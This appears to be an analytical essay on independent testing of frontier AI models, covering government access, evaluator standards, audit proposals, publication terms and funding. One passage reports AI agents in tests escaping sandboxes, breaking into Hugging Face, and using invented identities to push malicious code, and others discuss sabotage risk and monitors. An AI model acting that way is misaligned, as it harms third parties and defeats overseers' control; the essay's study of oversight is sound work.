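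Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the repaired safeguards might well work, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. But the testers who approved the repair worked within OpenAI's programme, and the independent body that had found the flaw never got to test the repair. A company that changes its safeguards after an outside test should give the evaluator a few more days to test the changes.

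### Britain loses and regains early access

AISI relies on voluntary cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, for a reason that had little to do with testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

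Anthropic gave part of the explanation in its announcement. Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, and the company was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners, "as quickly as possible".

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the administration said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official also said that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

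*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. It is less clear whether OpenAI held anything back, because the company declined to comment and AISI had already examined part of Astra's behaviour for the system card published at the start of the month.

The American request had some logic, because a government may want to repair its own systems before more people can use a model that can find flaws in widely used software. But AISI is a close ally's testing body, and Britain has systems to repair too. The hold also removed the best-funded government tester from the review of Mythos 5.1, so American officials may have had less evidence for their own decisions.

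The White House reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which credits the Telegraph with first reporting the change. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

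Such testing can provide outside evidence for a developer's risk rating. On 1 December AISI reported that Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. AISI considered this support for OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity, which rests partly on a browser attack that the company hasn't described in full. The conditions favoured the models, because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results came out almost three months after Astra's system card, too late to inform the original release.

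### Secret testing in the United States

The public knows little about the American government's own arrangements for testing AI models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under an executive order, a classified test of hacking ability determines which models count as "covered frontier models", so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to meet that definition.

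Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing effort in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish some of its evaluations. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes a public tier of tests alongside the classified ones. The public tier would start with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing where AI-generated material came from. Federal agencies could then require evidence from the public tests before buying an AI system. The government has used a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995.

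Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an alternative to Taylor's plan, a standards body that the leading companies would pay for. The companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Still, 30 days would be much longer than many evaluators get now.

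Publishing tests might show attackers what to avoid or teach developers how to pass. Taylor answers that the encryption protecting federal systems uses public methods, which people trust because the government developed them in the open. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a good cipher is designed to stay secure when everyone knows how it works, while a biology test can lose its value when its questions leak. CAISI could still publish each test's purpose and results without the questions.

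### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have started to agree on minimum terms. Their main standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient depends on the test. A study of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice may need only the public product, while a study of weapons knowledge needs a version that doesn't refuse to answer.

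AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators information relevant to the test, including the model's standing instructions, details of its training, the developer's own results, and known weaknesses. If customers can train the model further on their own data, evaluators should be able to do so too. Otherwise a customer could bring out a dangerous ability that no evaluator had a chance to find.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its own rules for applying it. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it tested and how long it had them, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. This last rule helps keep readers from mistaking a weak test for a clean result.

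SecureBio accepts money from companies to cover the cost of some assessments. To protect its independence, it never lets payment depend on the result, discloses whether it was paid, and doesn't allow any developer to control its research. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares scores on them with scores on the tasks it shares. It gives companies only summary scores for its private tests, so that they can't train a model to do better on particular questions.

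SecureBio can refuse a payment that depends on the result, but these rules leave one conflict of interest because it still needs companies to invite it back. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, and more sources of funding would help, but only a legal right of access would remove the dependence that Chan described.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader access. Auditors would examine a whole company instead of one model at a time, because a model can cause harm through poor security or reckless internal use even if the company never releases it. They would see how the company trains its models and uses its computing power, read records of its decisions, and interview its staff. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

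Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. These are separate from the similarly named levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. An AAL-1 audit, which corresponds to the best current practice, covers a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company says. AAL-2 involves more private information and less trust in the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

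At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so for now even a careful outside evaluator mostly has to assume that the company supplied the right model and answered questions truthfully.

The paper's proposed rules on independence resemble those for financial auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they also know the current obstacles firsthand.

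### What wider access costs

Wider access creates risks for the developer and for everyone else. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. Someone who tests the safeguards closely will learn how to get past them, and a leak of those methods would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

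Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do. Evaluators could use accounts that expire automatically and show them only what their task requires, while the company keeps a record of everything they do. They could read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room on the company's premises. These measures take staff time, and a company preparing a release may have few people to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to reduce negotiation.

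Those measures mainly protect against people who steal or misuse information. By the summer of 2026, it was clear that the model itself could also take unauthorised actions during an outside test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an AISI test in which researchers recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent used invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

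AISI had deliberately turned off the cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access. Both choices can make a test more informative, and AL1 includes the ability to turn off filters. So the access that lets evaluators see what a model can do also makes an accident more dangerous. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls had contributed, along with the model's behaviour. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

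In a later test of Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Developers have had worse accidents in their own tests. During an OpenAI safety test, the company's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Taylor notes that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own testing. If OpenAI can lose track of its models, a small nonprofit will struggle to contain them without help. For the riskiest cyber tests, evaluators should probably work on isolated systems that the developer provides, though this makes them more dependent on the company.

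A thorough evaluation can also delay a release. If the company keeps changing the model during those 20 business days, the evaluator may test something quite different from the final product. Testing earlier versions during training would spread out the work. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, favours this early testing because a capable model with bad aims could do harm before any release.

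### Who is left out

Most academics can use only the public model or special programmes for customers. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards. A university virologist who joined could use the model for research, but would not get the version without safety filters that SecureBio asks for, or the information about internal tests that evaluators need to check a company's claims.

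Researchers outside the United States face further obstacles. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain had a government minister to lobby for its testers in the autumn, but a university in Nairobi or São Paulo has nobody with comparable influence.

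Academics can still do useful work on models that anyone can download. They can freely examine those models' internal calculations, which even AISI may be unable to do with a private model. Someone who found a good way to detect sandbagging could publish it for others to try, but would then have to persuade a company to let an evaluator use it on the models that matter most.

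## What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator with excellent access is of little use to the public if the company can decide what the evaluator publishes. The two usually agree on publication terms before the evaluator sees anything confidential, and these terms have changed several times since 2025. METR has worked under most versions of them and has written fairly openly about how they limited it.

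### How attestation works

An attestation is a public statement in which an independent party says that it has seen withheld material and gives its conclusions. For instance, the company that worried about giant pumpkins might let a horticulturalist read its secret growing plan. The horticulturalist could then write that the company's 50 questions deal with the step where most beginners fail, without revealing the step.

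A statement like that can make a secret test much more convincing. If the statement cut the sceptic's doubt about a hidden test from 50% to 10%, a pass would leave them 34% sure of real uplift instead of 16%.

STREAM gives companies credit for details they keep private if an independent body vouches for those details in the model report. This helps most with threat models, which companies can rarely publish in full.

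Before relying on an attestation, a reader needs to know whether the evaluator saw the full material, a summary, or only the company's replies to questions. The reader also needs to know what the company cut from the evaluator's statement and whether the cuts affected the conclusion, who paid for the work, and whether anyone could have blocked or changed the statement. An attestation is worth much less if the company paid for it, provided only a summary, and could rewrite it.

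### Approval of the whole report

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had the right to review and approve the whole report before publication. OpenAI also supplied part of METR's evidence by completing an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on.

A company's right to change an evaluator's wording does more damage than a right to block publication. Suppose an evaluator reviews 200 company claims, 100 sound and 100 unsound, and judges 90% of each kind correctly. It writes 100 favourable reports, 90 of them about sound claims. If companies block the unfavourable reports, readers can still be 90% confident in a favourable one. But if companies get half of the unfavourable reports softened until they look favourable, there will be 150 favourable reports, only 95 of them about sound claims, and readers' confidence should fall to 63%.

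Under this arrangement, readers have to trust that the company didn't use its power that way.

### Reading the unredacted report

METR got better terms from Anthropic two months later. Anthropic had written a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own harmful actions will contribute to a catastrophe. It gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked for public comment on the redactions.

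METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were fair, whether it had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which assured readers that nothing else had been removed.

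METR listed the other material it had seen, including an internal team's draft review of the report and samples of data from earlier tests. It had interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist, and METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish the answers.

The review improved the public report. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had privately shared an estimate of how much more computing power went into training Claude Opus 4. Anthropic kept the estimate secret, and METR agreed that it should. METR's list of problems shrank from 23 to 12 between drafts of the review, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

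In March 2026 METR did the same for a Claude Opus 4.6 report with only five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether Anthropic had given the right reason for each one. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property. METR agreed about three, but wrote that the fourth was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had made the remaining redaction for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR added that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

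This kind of review covers only what the company chose to write down. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers were not in its own report. For example, it admitted that its experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability to do this. Readers know this only because METR passed it on. METR also dropped one criticism after Anthropic privately explained the issue, and readers learned that a good explanation existed but not what it was. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have made these facts public.

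### The right to leave silently

METR's next arrangement covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and a wide range of private information. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, it wrote the public report.

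None of the companies had the right to approve that report. They got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on deals under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

But any company could leave without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. It could apparently read METR's private report about it first. Only companies that could accept their results had a reason to stay.

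This could bias the public's view. Suppose 20 companies start an assessment, the evaluator finds serious problems at eight of them, and six of those eight leave silently. The public report covers the remaining 14 companies and describes serious problems at two, or 14%. Every sentence in it could be accurate, but the true figure is 40%. If the evaluator had named all 20 companies at the start, readers would know that six had left and that the true figure was between 10% and 40%.

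Companies' right to leave can also affect what an evaluator writes about those that stay. METR admits that its need for good relationships influenced the project. It objected to redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

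METR stands by its conclusions, and the bias may have been small in this case. Four of the largest developers stayed, although METR judged that their agents plausibly could start small unauthorised operations. That finding was less awkward for any one company because it applied to the group. Future assessments could let companies leave only before they see their results, and could publish the list of participants at the start.

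### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and then Sam Altman of OpenAI said they would welcome such evaluators. Within days, outside experts responded with a letter setting conditions for the arrangement, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

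Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The companies were less generous in private negotiations. On 13 October Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, in a story BNN Bloomberg carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the two sides had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

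Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that companies and evaluators find it hard to agree because what evaluators need to know to judge a model's risk may be what a company considers crucial intellectual property.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators, because those it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when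 it had made large cuts.

These replies confirm part of the story. Under its rule for new firms, Anthropic has the same power over their reports that OpenAI had over METR's in 2025. Anthropic's reason was that new evaluators are still learning. That would justify checking a draft for mistakes, but not a right to withhold approval.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun getting employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. In early coverage, Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

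### What METR could publish from inside Anthropic

METR published its first major results under the new terms on 5 November. It had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on computing power, staffing and use of AI.

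METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement on redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

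Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their "key findings". Anthropic kept that promise only if "findings" means conclusions without the evidence readers need to judge them. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Readers have good reason to want the evidence behind an estimate with such a wide range.

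On the same day, METR showed how useful an attestation can be. Anthropic's public report in August had acknowledged a large speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

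Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it sounded more definite than the private text. Only someone who had read both could have told the public this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but readers still learned that METR disagreed.

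The share of important evidence that Anthropic withheld seems to have grown since the sabotage reviews, in which redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions. The change of subject from sabotage to the pace of research probably explains much of this, because evidence about how fast a company's research is going is close to a description of how the company does that research. Evaluators with deeper access will also see more that they can't publish.

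### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Each evaluator gets access to selected material for its own topic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

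Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

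Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but an employee's candid comment may be the only evidence of a problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

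Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

| Arrangement | What the company controlled | What readers still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | The whole report | Whether OpenAI's approval had influenced the conclusions |
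| METR on Anthropic's sabotage reports, October 2025 and March 2026 | The redactions in its own report, which METR assessed publicly | How much important information was only in private correspondence |
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Which of its private facts METR could use, and whether to stay | Whether any company had left |
| METR inside Anthropic, November 2026 | Redactions of any non-public information | What most of the best evidence was |
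| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redactions of confidential information, and confirmation of what staff say | Apollo has yet to report |

Outside evaluators can now publish conclusions that AI companies dislike, which matters a great deal. But the companies have been slower to give up control over the evidence, so evaluators often can't prove those conclusions.

### Who pays the evaluators

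METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has much closer financial ties to the company. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, will do the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic as both a client and a supplier.

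Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a huge firm with many other clients and could survive losing this contract, but the people who run its AI business might still be reluctant to publish something that damaged the relationship. If Anthropic's rule for new firms applies to Faculty, which Anthropic pays, Faculty will also need Anthropic's approval to publish.

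Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government but that neither source existed yet. A pooled fund would be clearly better, because no single company could cut off an evaluator's income. But companies could still decide which evaluators get access, and BNN Bloomberg reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

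An evaluator that depends on government money might hesitate to criticise a model the government wants to use or a company it favours. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Ideally, evaluators would have several sources of income, so that no single funder could punish them for a report. Until then, readers should treat a favourable report from a paid evaluator with more caution than a critical one, because the evaluator had less to gain from criticism.

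### Why access is not evidence

The announcements of autumn 2026 were mostly about access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access that companies have promised produces useful results.

An evaluator with a desk, a company laptop and a building pass may still learn nothing about a model's dangers. They also need a question they can answer with the available material, and a method that could show the company was wrong. EconoTimes quotes a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models.

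Evaluators may not be able to publish much of what they learn. METR probably understands Anthropic's research better than any other outside organisation, but the public has METR's conclusion, some of the supporting figures, and a list of important evidence that the public can't see. Stanciuc also points out that there are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. A company could therefore get credit for openness by announcing that it has embedded evaluators, before the evaluators have published anything.

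### Publishing the evidence or trusting the evaluator

Ajeya Cotra, who helped produce METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra is writing about the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Auditors have little to verify in that field, Cotra argues, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger.

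Cotra gives three reasons. First, companies would learn from one another's safety practices, since it is legally and socially difficult for competitors to share details in private. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. Third, readers could judge whether an evaluator's investigation was rigorous or friendly, which is hard to tell if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

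Cotra's example is METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. METR described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. Readers would have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but not that it had judged every difficult scientific question correctly.

On the opposing side, Anthropic argues that some important evidence can't be public, because publishing everything relevant to safety would help malicious people and expose commercially sensitive facts, such as details of training and computing power. It prefers to give evaluators deep access, so that they can understand its systems about as well as it does, and to have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

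Confidentiality can also make companies more candid. Anthropic might not have told METR about the faults in its sabotage experiments if METR had been required to publish every document it received. An evaluator who spends weeks inside a company also learns things that are hard to put in a table, such as which internal figures the staff distrust. Many companies would refuse to let outside evaluators in if they had to publish all the evidence as a condition.

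This argument works best when competent people would draw the same conclusion from the evidence. An accountant can vouch for a company's cash balance because accountants agree on how to count cash. METR had no such agreement to rely on at Anthropic, so its verdict is harder for readers to accept without seeing the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment supported its main estimate, which suggests that some did not.

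Trust in the evaluators is also limited. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism. Someone who distrusts METR on those grounds has no reason to accept its judgement of a secret document, but could still check a published measurement.

Which side is right depends on the kind of evidence. A biological threat model is too dangerous to publish, so the best available check is a confidential reading by trusted experts. Most evidence about loss of control wouldn't help a terrorist, and the main obstacle to publishing it is commercial. But figures showing how a company doubled its pace of research could help its rivals do the same, which would increase the risk. Results on how often a monitor misses a misbehaving model are less sensitive because they would mostly help rivals build better monitors, which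 is the kind of sharing Cotra wants.

When evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could read the same material and publish a separate conclusion. If the two agreed, readers would have some of the assurance that scientists get from repeating an experiment. Readers would also learn from a disagreement, which would show that the conclusion depends on the evaluator. OpenAI's four evaluators can't do much of this yet, because each is examining something different.
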